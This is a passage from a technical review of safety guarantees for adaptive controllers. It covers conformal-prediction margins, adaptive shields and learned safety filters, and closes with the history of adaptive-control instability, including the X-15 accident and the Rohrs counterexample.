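Safety now depends on $\delta$. Suppose the range has shrunk to 5.8–6.2 m/s² on a dry road, the designer has set $\delta$ to zero, and the road then freezes. If the car brakes at half pressure and measures 1.5 m/s², the new data are consistent only with values from 2.4 to 3.6 m/s². No value fits both the old and new data, so the set is empty, which proves that an assumption was false, and the controller can fall back on the worst case. But if the car brakes at only 5% of full pressure and measures 0.15 m/s², the new data are consistent with anything up to 9 m/s². The old range does not change, and the controller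 keeps planning with a bound of 0.2 m/s² around a value that is wrong by 3 m/s².

A designer who allows for ice at any moment needs a $\delta$ of about 3 m/s² per step. After two steps of coasting, the range is back to the full 1 to 8 m/s², so except during hard braking, the method offers little more than a fixed worst-case design.

### Turning the set into a safety margin

Robust adaptive MPC plans with the whole set. For each candidate sequence of actions, the planner computes a tube, a region that contains every path the system could take under any parameter value in $\Theta_t$ and any permitted disturbance. It accepts the sequence only if the entire tube satisfies the constraints. After the first action, it updates the set and plans again. If the parameters are constant, the set can only shrink, so the rest of an accepted plan remains safe at the next step. If they change, the planner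 has to widen the set in advance, by $k\delta$ for a prediction $k$ steps ahead, so that the next set always lies inside the one the old plan allowed for.

This makes the plan sensitive to the assumed rate of change. For the car with at least 2.6 m/s² of braking, the worst-case stopping distance rises from 27.7 m to 29.6 m if the braking can weaken by 0.1 m/s² every second. If it can weaken by 0.5 m/s² every second, no distance is long enough, because in the worst case braking falls to zero while the car is still moving at 5.2 m/s. The designer also has to assume a minimum level of grip to get a usable plan.

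An adaptive control barrier function works with a single estimate $\hat\theta$ and keeps a margin for its error $e = \hat\theta - \theta$. Take a system with one state, $\dot x = f(x) + \varphi(x)\theta + g(x)u$, and a safe set $h(x) \ge 0$. The method protects the quantity

$$B = h(x) - \frac{e^2}{2\Gamma}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the speed of adaptation. If the estimator changes $\hat\theta$ at the rate $-\Gamma\varphi(x)h'(x)$, most of the terms that contain the unknown error cancel, and

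$$\dot B = h'(x)\left[f(x) + \varphi(x)\hat\theta + g(x)u\right] + \frac{e}{\Gamma}\,\dot\theta$$

The first term contains only known quantities. When $\theta$ is constant, the second term is zero, so the filter can choose $u$ to keep $B$ from falling below zero, which also keeps $h$ positive. Because $e$ is unknown, the filter uses the largest error still possible. Set-membership estimation can lower this maximum, which reduces the margin. When $\theta$ drifts, the filter must also allow for the second term, which requires a bound on $\dot\theta$. A sudden jump in $\theta$ changes $e$ at once, and $B$ may fall below zero before the filter can respond.

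Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, point out that these methods typically need disturbance bounds stated in advance, restrictive model forms or assumptions about probability distributions. These requirements can make the controller far too cautious when the model is flexible, such as a neural network.

### Adaptive conformal inference

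Conformal prediction derives the bound from a record of past prediction errors. For a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 10%, it finds the error size that only 10% of the recorded errors exceed. The prediction set contains every outcome within that distance of the prediction. If past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. A change in the dynamics breaks this condition because errors after the change are larger than those before it.

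Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to deal with such changes. It replaces the fixed $\alpha$ by a working value $\alpha_t$, which it corrects after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ slightly. Once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the set contains every possible outcome.

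With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, three misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ to 0.055, 0.01 and then −0.035, at which point the set becomes unbounded. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a version in which the set is unbounded when $\alpha_t$ is below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded errors. In that version, the set stays bounded until the third miss only if at least 99 errors have been recorded.

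The method guarantees a long-run rate. According to the bound that Huriot and colleagues give, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

For 1,000 steps this is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the guarantee allows about 119 misses. On its own, it would allow all of them to fall just after a change. The update rule spreads them out somewhat. It keeps $\alpha_t$ between about −0.045 and 1.005, so no stretch of 100 steps can contain more than about 30 misses. That is still three times the target rate, and it could occur just after a change, when a reliable bound matters most.

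A calm period makes this worse. If the errors stay small compared with past errors, $\alpha_t$ keeps rising and reaches 0.6 after 100 steps without a miss. It then takes 14 misses in a row to make the set unbounded. At 20 steps per second, a car moving at 12 m/s travels 8.4 m with a wrong bound before that happens.

The method can also meet its target rate without being very useful. After a large change, it can produce nine unbounded sets and then one that is too small, which gives a miss rate of exactly 10%. This pattern ends once the record contains enough new errors. Until then, whenever the set is unbounded, the filter cannot show that any action is safe and needs a fallback such as braking or hovering, though for the car on ice, braking may already be too late.

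A single large miss can cause an accident, though not every miss does. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard update for treating a near-miss and a catastrophe the same. They replace $\mathrm{err}_t$ with $\mathrm{err}_t(1 + \beta c)$, where $c$ measures how badly the system broke its constraint, from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.295 instead of 0.045, enough to take it from 0.1 to its most cautious setting. They prove that the long-run average of $c$ cannot exceed $\alpha/\beta$, provided the controller can always find an action that satisfies the widened margin.

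In a simulation of a car on a hill with $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard method broke the constraint in 5.98% of steps. The cost-aware method broke it in 1.53% but performed the task slightly worse. In another simulation, an oscillator's dynamics changed and both methods left the permitted region, with ten violations for the standard method and one for the cost-aware method. The cost-aware method could not prevent that violation because it makes its larger correction only after one occurs.

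### Bounding the error of a model that keeps adapting

The same update is harder to apply to a model that predicts accelerations. The quantity to bound is then the residual $d(t)$, the difference between the true rate of change of the state and the model's prediction. Sensors that measure positions and speeds do not reveal it directly. Cherenson and Panagou therefore measure its accumulated effect. At each step $t_k$, they look back over one planning horizon $T$, and find the stretch between two times $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ in which the model went most wrong:

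$$S_k = \max_{\tau_1 \le \tau_2} \left\lVert x(\tau_2) - x(\tau_1) - \int_{\tau_1}^{\tau_2} f_{\text{model}}\, ds \right\rVert$$

The planner needs a bound that holds over its whole horizon, but the method can score a prediction only after that horizon has passed. By then, the controller has made several new plans. The method therefore keeps one threshold $q$ for each step of the horizon and updates them in turn. A threshold rises when the score exceeds it and falls slightly otherwise.

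The last step converts $q$, a bound on accumulated error, into a bound on the residual at any moment. Assume that the residual can change by at most $L$ per second. If it peaks at $D$, it takes at least $D/L$ seconds to fall to zero, and over that time it adds at least $D^2/(2L)$ to the accumulated error. So if the accumulated error is at most $q$, the peak is at most

$$D = \sqrt{2Lq}$$

A second formula covers residuals that cannot fall to zero within one horizon. With $q = 0.16$ m/s and $L = 2$ m/s³, the margin is 0.8 m/s². With $L = 8$ m/s³, it doubles to 1.6 m/s². When a braking car meets ice, the residual jumps by 3 m/s² almost at once, so $L$ and the margin would both have to be very large. The method thus replaces assumptions about the size of the error with an assumption about how fast it can change.

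In a simulation by Cherenson and Panagou, a quadcopter had five seconds to fly 9 m in changing wind, passing through a narrow gap between obstacles. Its neural-network model adapted all its layers in flight. The bound on the model's error was meant to hold 90% of the time. It held 98.77% of the time, and the quadcopter passed through the gap. When the network was frozen, its errors grew and the bound grew with them. The bound still held 94.0% of the time, but the tube became too wide for the gap, so the quadcopter stayed safe but did not reach its goal. A third version took its bound from a disturbance observer. That bound was smaller but held only 50% of the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle.

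This is good evidence that a trustworthy bound provides safety and an accurate model provides performance, although it comes from a single course. The theory explains less of the result than it seems to. At 20 steps per second, the flight lasts 100 steps and each of the ten thresholds receives at most ten updates, far too few for a long-run rate to be very informative. The simulated wind also included random noise that jumps from step to step, which violates the assumed limit $L$.

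*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* more simply makes the margin proportional to the latest surprise, a measure of how improbable the new observation was under the model. It also limits how far the model can change in one update. Its guarantee assumes that the one-step prediction error is bounded, and the margin grows only after the first surprising observation arrives.

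### Learned safety filters with adaptive thresholds

Some filters learn to rate safety directly. Huriot and colleagues use a network that estimates the smallest safety margin the system will have if it takes a given action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. When the rating of the planned action falls below a threshold, the filter switches to a learned safe policy. Ratings can become too high in new conditions, so the method compares each rating with an updated one computed at the next step, records how much too high the first was, and uses adaptive conformal inference to raise the threshold accordingly.

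A simulated car was trained at constant speed, and then its speed and steering were randomly disturbed by up to 100%. In runs of about 600 steps, the car spent 17.8 steps below the required safety rating without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. In a harder task with camera images and movable obstacles, it spent 287.2 of 1,000 steps below the rating without a filter, 140.1 with the fixed threshold and 19.9 with the adaptive one, which had a target miss rate of 10%. But the number of goals the car reached per run also fell, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the adaptive one.

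These figures count low ratings by the learned network, not collisions. The error signal has a similar weakness because it compares consecutive ratings from the same network. It detects changed dynamics only when they alter the motion from one step to the next, and the new rating is still based on the old dynamics for the rest of the journey.

### Robust conformal planning

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, object that a guarantee averaged over time does not protect any particular moment. They want a bound that holds throughout a run with a stated probability, such as 90%. Their method assumes that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates which conditions apply. A generative model trained on many conditions produces artificial prediction errors for the measured value. The planner bases its bound on these errors instead of old data, then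 adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real errors.

The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving vehicles and ten changed environments, five of which the generative model had not seen. With a bound computed under the original conditions, the controller often caused collisions when it planned only once, at the start. Frequent replanning prevented many of these collisions, even where the bound no longer held at the target rate. With the extra margin, the bounds met their 90% target in all ten environments and the controller was almost always safe.

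This guarantee requires a limit on how far the artificial errors can differ from the real ones, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that no one can know this limit without prior information or test data. The computation is also too slow to finish within one 125-millisecond simulation step, because producing 500 to 1,000 artificial errors raises the time per plan from 42 milliseconds to just under 500. The tests changed only the behaviour of the other vehicles, and only once per run. The idea might also work on ice if a measurement such as road temperature indicated the available grip before the car needed it.

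### Filters that infer hidden parameters

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to combine a safety filter with a rapidly adapting policy. Its method, SafeDPA, builds on the ideas of Rapid Motor Adaptation and adds a dynamics model, also trained in simulation. It then adjusts this model and the network that infers the hidden conditions on a small set of real data. In operation, a barrier-function filter uses the model to find the safe action closest to the policy's choice.

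Xiao and colleagues trained the encoder that summarises the hidden conditions together with the dynamics model, rather than with the policy as in the original. When they trained it with the policy, its summary did not contain enough information to predict motion accurately. A summary that is good enough for choosing actions may therefore lack the information needed to check them.

In the hardware test, a model car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In some runs, it also dragged an object that it had never dragged in training. The table shows the share of safe runs.

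| Load | SafeDPA | SafeDPA without real data | Adaptive policy trained with a collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Chair | 100% | 45% | 25% |
| None | 75% | 34% | 25% |

SafeDPA's theorem guarantees that the car never leaves the safe set if the errors of the model and the inferred summary stay below fixed limits in every state. Since a quarter of the runs without a load were unsafe, at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed on the real car. The real data made the model about ten times as accurate and more than doubled the share of safe runs without a load. So accuracy did affect safety here, because the filter's margin was too narrow for the less accurate model.

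Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let the margin adapt as well. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of pre-trained functions,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

and finds the weights $b_i$ by least squares from recent observations, without retraining a network. Near an obstacle, the shield draws several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each and subtracts a margin based on adaptive conformal prediction. It picks one of the best actions that remain safe. If none does, it picks the least bad.

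During training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction each varied from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The hardest tests used more obstacles and values outside this range (0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal). The shield, combined with training that penalised risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six established methods, even though those methods received the true hidden parameters. The checks lengthened runs by about 5% to 45%.

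The parameters stayed constant within each episode, so these tests do not show what happens when friction drops halfway through a run. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than it may appear, because it only bounds the rate of violations by $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the rate at which the error bound fails and $\bar\epsilon$ depends on how often the shield cannot find a safe action. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 11.8%, but the theorem allows $\bar\epsilon$ to be close to 1 after a severe change. Kwon and colleagues warn that users may trust such guarantees too much when the training data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

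### Tightening the limits before a change

Most of these margins grow only after the model has made errors. Tomashevskiy proposes to forecast the next change and restrict the system in advance if it is unlikely to adapt in time. One network condenses recent observations into a context $\hat\kappa_t$, a list of numbers that describes current conditions. Another forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the two is the predicted change:

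$$A_t = \lVert \hat\kappa_{t+10} - \hat\kappa_t \rVert$$

The method compares it with the system's recovery capacity $C$. To measure $C$, it collects the changes during training after which the rate of violations over the next 1,000 steps stayed below a tolerated level, and takes a high quantile of their sizes. The ratio and the resulting risk limit are

$$\rho_t = \frac{A_t}{C}, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0, \rho_t - 1)$$

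apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the predicted change is 3 and the capacity is 2, the ratio is 1.5. With a normal risk limit $\tau_0$ of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the limit drops to 0.4. When the ratio is 1 or less, the limit stays at 0.5.

In the experiment, a simulated car merged into highway traffic. The traffic switched between regimes that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise, with a 50% chance of switching at each step. The driving agent learned over 20,000 steps to estimate the value of each manoeuvre. Tomashevskiy compared four variants, each with ten random seeds. The baseline had no protection. The "adjustment" variant reduced the reward for risky actions whenever the ratio exceeded 1. The "shield" variant replaced any action whose estimated risk, based on gaps and time to collision, exceeded $\tau_t$. The full method did both.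 The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Variant | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.90 ± 0.69 | 8.40 ± 0.39 | 6.98 ± 0.54 |
| Adjustment | 5.60 ± 2.18 | 4.15 ± 2.67 | 5.98 ± 0.54 |
| Shield | 5.10 ± 1.18 | 3.35 ± 1.67 | 3.08 ± 0.64 |
| Full method | 4.40 ± 1.03 | 5.35 ± 0.98 | 4.02 ± 0.31 |

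The full method had clearly fewer violations than the baseline, but the intervals of the three protected variants overlap in the first column, so the results do not establish which works best after a switch. Some figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. For both the adjustment and the shield variants, the reported rate for the worst window of 1,000 steps is lower than the average over such windows, which is impossible under those definitions. Either the paper computed these measures differently from how it defines them, or some figures are wrong.

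It is also unclear whether the ratio helped, because no variant used a shield with a constant risk limit, which might have done equally well. Present conditions also provided little information for the forecast, because they switched so often that conditions ten steps ahead were almost independent of them. The paper does not report rewards or completed merges, so the safer variants may simply have driven more timidly.

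*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), an earlier paper from May, provides one of the missing comparisons. Its method, LILAC+, combines three kinds of limits. The first adjusts the required gaps and times to collision to current and predicted traffic. The second uses the ratio of predicted change to recovery capacity. The third spreads a budget of permitted safety costs over the remaining steps. For example, a budget of 10 with 1,000 steps left allows 0.01 per step, and less when the predicted risk or the ratio used in the second limit is high.

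In the same merging task, an agent without constraints committed an average of 165.10 violations, one with fixed constraints 4.76, and LILAC+ 1.55. Their rewards were 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70, respectively. Fixed constraints accounted for 98% of the total reduction in violations. The adaptive limits in LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but lowered the reward by a further 8%. LILAC+ read the current traffic regime directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer it.

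### When past changes are a poor guide

The method can overestimate recovery capacity because it uses only changes from which the system recovered. Suppose that in training the system recovered from all 100 changes of size 1 but only 20 of 100 changes of size 5. The list of recoveries then has 120 entries, and its 90% quantile is 5. The method would treat a change of size 5 as within the system's capacity, although the system did not recover from four out of five such changes. A better measure would count failures too and take the largest size at which the system recovered from nearly all changes.

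Even a correct capacity does not help if the forecast misses the change. A network trained only on summer traffic has no basis for predicting the first ice of winter, so it predicts a change near zero. The ratio then stays below 1, and the risk limit stays at its normal value until the car is on the ice. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that LILAC+ can fail when conditions change abruptly in ways that its predictor does not cover. Since the ratio can only tighten the normal limit, that limit has to be strict enough on its own for any change the designer cannot expect the system to predict.

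## Does faster adaptation make control unstable?

An ordinary controller is a feedback loop that measures an error, acts, and measures the result. A controller that also adjusts its own settings contains a second loop, because each adjustment changes its next actions, which change the next errors, which drive the next adjustment. Any feedback loop can start to oscillate if it reacts strongly to late information, so a faster update is not always safer. Control engineers encountered this problem when they built the first self-tuning autopilots in the 1950s, and most of what they know about it comes from systems with only a few adjustable settings.

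### The MIT rule and the effect of delay

Aircraft need different control settings at different heights and speeds. In 1958, Whitaker, Yamron and Kezer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed adjusting the settings in flight so that the aircraft would behave like a reference model of the ideal response. Let $e$ be the gap between the actual and the ideal response, and $k$ an adjustable gain. The MIT rule, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, place at the root of later adaptive control, is

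$$\dot k = -\gamma\, e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial k}$$

This moves $k$ in the direction that reduces the squared error. The adaptation gain $\gamma$ sets the speed.

Suppose a planner asks a car for a deceleration $r$, and the controller sets the brakes to $kr$. If full braking gives a deceleration $b$, the car slows by $bkr$. The error is $e = (bk - 1)r$, and the correct gain is $1/b$. The derivative $\partial e/\partial k$ is $br$. The controller does not know $b$, but $b$ is positive, so the designer can absorb it into $\gamma$ and use $\dot k = -\gamma e r$. For a constant request, the error then obeys

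$$\dot e = -g\,e, \qquad g = \gamma b r^2$$

It decays exponentially, and a higher $\gamma$ always makes it decay faster. But if the brakes take $\tau$ seconds to respond, the present error reflects the gain of $\tau$ seconds ago:

$$\dot e(t) = -g\,e(t-\tau)$$

A steady oscillation $e = \cos(\omega t)$ satisfies this equation when $\omega = g$ and $g\tau = \pi/2$, about 1.57. The error dies out if $g\tau$ is below that value and grows if it is above. The table is for an icy road with $b = 3$ m/s², $\gamma = 1$ and a delay of 0.2 seconds.

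| Requested deceleration | $g$ (per second) | $g\tau$ | What the error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.75 | 0.15 | Dies out smoothly |
| 1 m/s² | 3 | 0.6 | Overshoots slightly, then dies out |
| 2 m/s² | 12 | 2.4 | Oscillates more and more |

A controller that adapts well in gentle braking can become unstable in a hard stop, because $g$ contains the square of the request. By contrast, a fixed linear controller that is stable for small commands is also stable for large ones, as long as the brakes and motors stay within their limits. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found the MIT rule could cause instability, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and making the adjustment.

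### An update rule with a stability proof

In the 1960s, several researchers stopped relying on the gradient and derived the update from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that cannot rise as the system runs. A system with one state is enough to show how. Let its output $y$ and the reference model's output $y_m$ follow

$$\dot y = -a y + b u, \qquad \dot y_m = -a_m y_m + b_m r$$

where $a$ and $b$ are unknown constants, $b$ is positive and $a_m$ is positive. The controller uses $u = k_r r + k_y y$. If it knew the system, it would choose $k_r^* = b_m/b$ and $k_y^* = (a - a_m)/b$, which make the two equations identical. For a system with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ and a reference model with $a_m = b_m = 3$, these ideal gains are 1.5 and −1.

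Write $\tilde k_r$ and $\tilde k_y$ for the distances of the actual gains from the ideal ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error $e = y - y_m$:

$$\dot e = -a_m e + b\,(\tilde k_r r + \tilde k_y y)$$

The candidate Lyapunov function combines the error in the output with the errors in the gains:

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{b}{2\gamma}\left(\tilde k_r^2 + \tilde k_y^2\right)$$

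Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = -a_m e^2 + b\,\tilde k_r\left(e r + \frac{\dot k_r}{\gamma}\right) + b\,\tilde k_y\left(e y + \frac{\dot k_y}{\gamma}\right)$$

The unknown $\tilde k_r$ and $\tilde k_y$ would normally make the sign of $\dot V$ impossible to determine. But the designer is free to choose the updates, and the choice

$$\dot k_r = -\gamma e r, \qquad \dot k_y = -\gamma e y$$

makes both brackets zero. What remains is $\dot V = -a_m e^2$, which is never positive.

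The error and the gains therefore stay bounded. The squared error, integrated over all time, cannot exceed $V(0)/a_m$, and for a bounded command the error tends to zero. The proof does not show that the gains reach their ideal values, which requires persistent excitation. With a constant command, any gains that satisfy $k_r + k_y = 0.5$ give the example system the correct steady output, so the update need not converge to the ideal values of 1.5 and −1.

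The proof also sets no upper limit on $\gamma$. A higher $\gamma$ shrinks the part of $V$ that comes from wrong gains, so in theory a controller that adapts faster loses less performance after each change. This conclusion depends on assumptions that Annaswamy and Fradkov set out for the general case: the designer knows the sign of $b$ and the order of the system, and only the parameters are unknown.

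A small violation restores the limit. Suppose the actuator follows its command with a lag of 0.05 seconds that the designer ignored, $k_y$ stays fixed at −1, and only $k_r$ adapts to a constant command. The error dynamics of the example then have the characteristic equation

$$0.05 s^3 + 1.05 s^2 + 3 s + 2\gamma r^2 = 0$$

The error decays to zero only if $1.05 \times 3 > 0.05 \times 2\gamma r^2$, by the standard Routh stability test, which means $\gamma r^2 < 31.5$. So $\gamma$ has to stay below 31.5 for a command of 1 and below 3.5 for a command of 3. Without the lag, $\gamma$ would have no upper limit.

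### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke apart in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

That system, the Honeywell MH-96, relied on neither a proof nor a learned model of the aircraft. It compared the measured rotation rates with the desired ones and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. A filter extracted the part of the control signal near 0.5 Hz, where the engineers expected instability to appear first. The MH-96 lowered the gain when this part exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as possible without visible oscillation. Pilots generally rated the aircraft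 as good as or better than the two X-15s with conventional control, especially during re-entry, when the dynamics changed most.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 adaptive controller. They cut the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface by 80% after 80 seconds to represent an electrical disturbance early in the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun, and the adaptive gains began to oscillate. The gains could not adjust to the damaged surface well enough for the aircraft to recover. A modern adaptive controller, which accounted for actuator limits and adjusted several parameters, completed the manoeuvre despite the same failure.

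The real aircraft rocked its wings too far and later recovered from its spin, but the simulated one did neither. Dydek and colleagues lacked flight recordings of the accident and worked from the radio transcript, so they assumed the 80% loss, which produced a similar sequence of events. They also modeled the pilot as a simple control loop. Their claim that a modern controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely goes well beyond this evidence.

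*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) stresses failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and an interface that influenced the pilot's decisions. A related presentation by the same three researchers, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, traces the disturbance to electrical arcing in a motor that drove an experiment on the wing tip. No one had required environmental testing of that equipment. The arcing began one minute after launch and lasted almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, but ground control kept telling the pilot, Adams, that he looked good. One of his main instruments could show two kinds of information, and he probably misread it while the aircraft yawed further from its path.

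Adams lost control of the aircraft before the MH-96 began to oscillate, so the oscillation did not cause the loss of control. He reported a spin at 10:34:01 and came out of it at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. The MH-96 started to oscillate at 10:34:37, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and the aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They add that the MH-96 was prone to such oscillation near its maximum gain, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented this one.

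This is strong evidence that an adaptive controller can make an emergency worse, but weaker evidence against fast adaptation, because the immediate problem was that the gain was too high. Control surfaces become more effective in denser air, so a diving aircraft needs lower gains. A controller that reduced them sooner might have done better.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By 1980, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little it took to break the guarantee. In their example, the designer believes that the system has one state, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The real system has two more:

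$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}\,u$$

Here $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The second fraction is the neglected part, which is well damped and settles in a fraction of a second, as a motor or sensor might. The reference model is $3/(s+3)$, so the ideal gains for the simplified system are the 1.5 and −1 calculated above. The simulations start near these values, at 1.14 and −0.65.

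The Routh test shows that, with fixed gains, this system stays stable until $k_y$ reaches about −17. But with adaptation switched on, two kinds of input can destabilise it.

One cause of instability is a command that oscillates at a particular frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second, the system delays its output by half a cycle (180°), so each correction arrives with the wrong sign and enlarges the error. The command $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ made the output and the gains grow until the system became violently unstable, although both gains were still at values that would have been stable if held fixed. An oscillation with a slightly larger amplitude at 8 radians per second, where the delay is only 133°, caused no instability.

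The other is a disturbance in the measured output, at any frequency. If the measurement contains an oscillation of amplitude $A$, so does the error, and the update $\dot k_y = -\gamma e y$ multiplies the two oscillations together. Their product, $A^2\sin^2\omega t$, is never negative and averages $A^2/2$, so $k_y$ drifts downwards even though the system has not changed. Under a constant command, $k_r$ rises to compensate. The output still looks almost normal while the gains move along the line $k_r + k_y = 0.5$, until $k_y$ is so negative that the neglected dynamics make the system unstable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated this in the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$, the system became unstable after several minutes of simulated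 time. A constant disturbance had the same effect, but took longer.

The two versions differ on how small a disturbance can cause instability. The 1982 version reported instability in simulations with disturbances of a few millionths. The 1985 version used disturbances between 0.1 and 3, and states that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. By that rule, cutting a disturbance from 0.5 to 0.000008 would increase the time to instability from several minutes to tens of thousands of years. The mechanism is real, but the 1982 simulations make it look far more urgent than the later theory does.

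Rohrs and colleagues also softened their verdict. In 1982, they concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. By 1985, they accepted them where there was a safety net, such as a known stable controller that could take over. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the explanation but pointed to practical remedies, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". A controller can monitor whether its data are informative, and add a test signal or stop adapting when they are not.

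Slowing the adaptation does not remove the problem. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) studied an instability that occurs in slow adaptation, and noted that small neglected time constants can destroy a property that the stability proofs rely on. In the disturbance example, a lower $\gamma$ only makes the gains drift more slowly towards the same failure.

### Four repairs and their costs

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two broad responses from the 1980s. Some researchers kept the update rule and required persistent excitation, which keeps the gains from drifting. But Rohrs and colleagues warned in 1985 that the system may then tolerate only extremely small disturbances, and that the test signal has to be strong at low frequencies. Other researchers changed the update rule so that the signals stay bounded and the remaining error is proportional to the size of the disturbance.

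A dead zone stops the update whenever the error is smaller than a threshold $e_0$, so noise and small disturbances cannot change the gains. However, the controller also never corrects errors below the threshold. If $e_0$ is 0.3 m/s², a car that brakes 0.2 m/s² too weakly will keep doing so. The designer also has to know how large the disturbances can be to choose $e_0$.

Leakage pulls the gain back towards a trusted value $k_0$, much as Lazar's estimator returns to its starting model:

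$$\dot k = -\gamma e y - \sigma(k - k_0)$$

A steady push of $\gamma A^2/2$ can now move the gain by at most $\gamma A^2/(2\sigma)$. With $A = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, this limit is 0.5, far too little to take $k_y$ from −0.65 to −17. But the pull also acts when the gain is right. In the braking example without delay, the controller settles where the two terms balance, leaving a fraction $\sigma/(g + \sigma)$ of the original gap. For $\sigma = 0.3$ per second, this fraction is 9% at a requested deceleration of 1 m/s² and 29% at 0.5 m/s², so the gain is least accurate when the car brakes gently.

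Projection keeps the gains inside a range fixed in advance and cancels any update that would take them out of it. It does not slow adaptation inside the range. However, the designer must know a range that contains the ideal gains, and the controller cannot reach them if the system changes so much that they fall outside it. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to neglected dynamics for linear systems whose states are all measurable. Shahab and Miller also rely on projection in *Revisiting Model Reference Adaptive Control*, and prove a more detailed bound on the closed-loop behaviour than the earlier result that bounded inputs keep the state bounded.

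Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size, so that large signals do not speed it up. In the braking example, the rule becomes $\dot k = -\gamma e r/(1 + r^2)$ and the effective speed becomes

$$g = \gamma b\,\frac{r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

This always stays below $\gamma b$, which is 3 per second on ice. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, $g\tau$ is below 0.6 for every request, and the hard stop that was unstable in the table becomes stable. However, the controller adapts more slowly. For example, at a request of 1 m/s², it adapts at 1.5 per second instead of 3.

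Engineers often combine these repairs because each addresses a different failure. Normalisation alone would not stop the slow drift in Rohrs and colleagues' example, and a dead zone alone would not stabilise an update that reacts too strongly to a large command. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* lists another problem, bursting, in which a quiet system suddenly oscillates after its parameters have drifted. The oscillation can supply the information that brings the parameters back, and then the cycle repeats.

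### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

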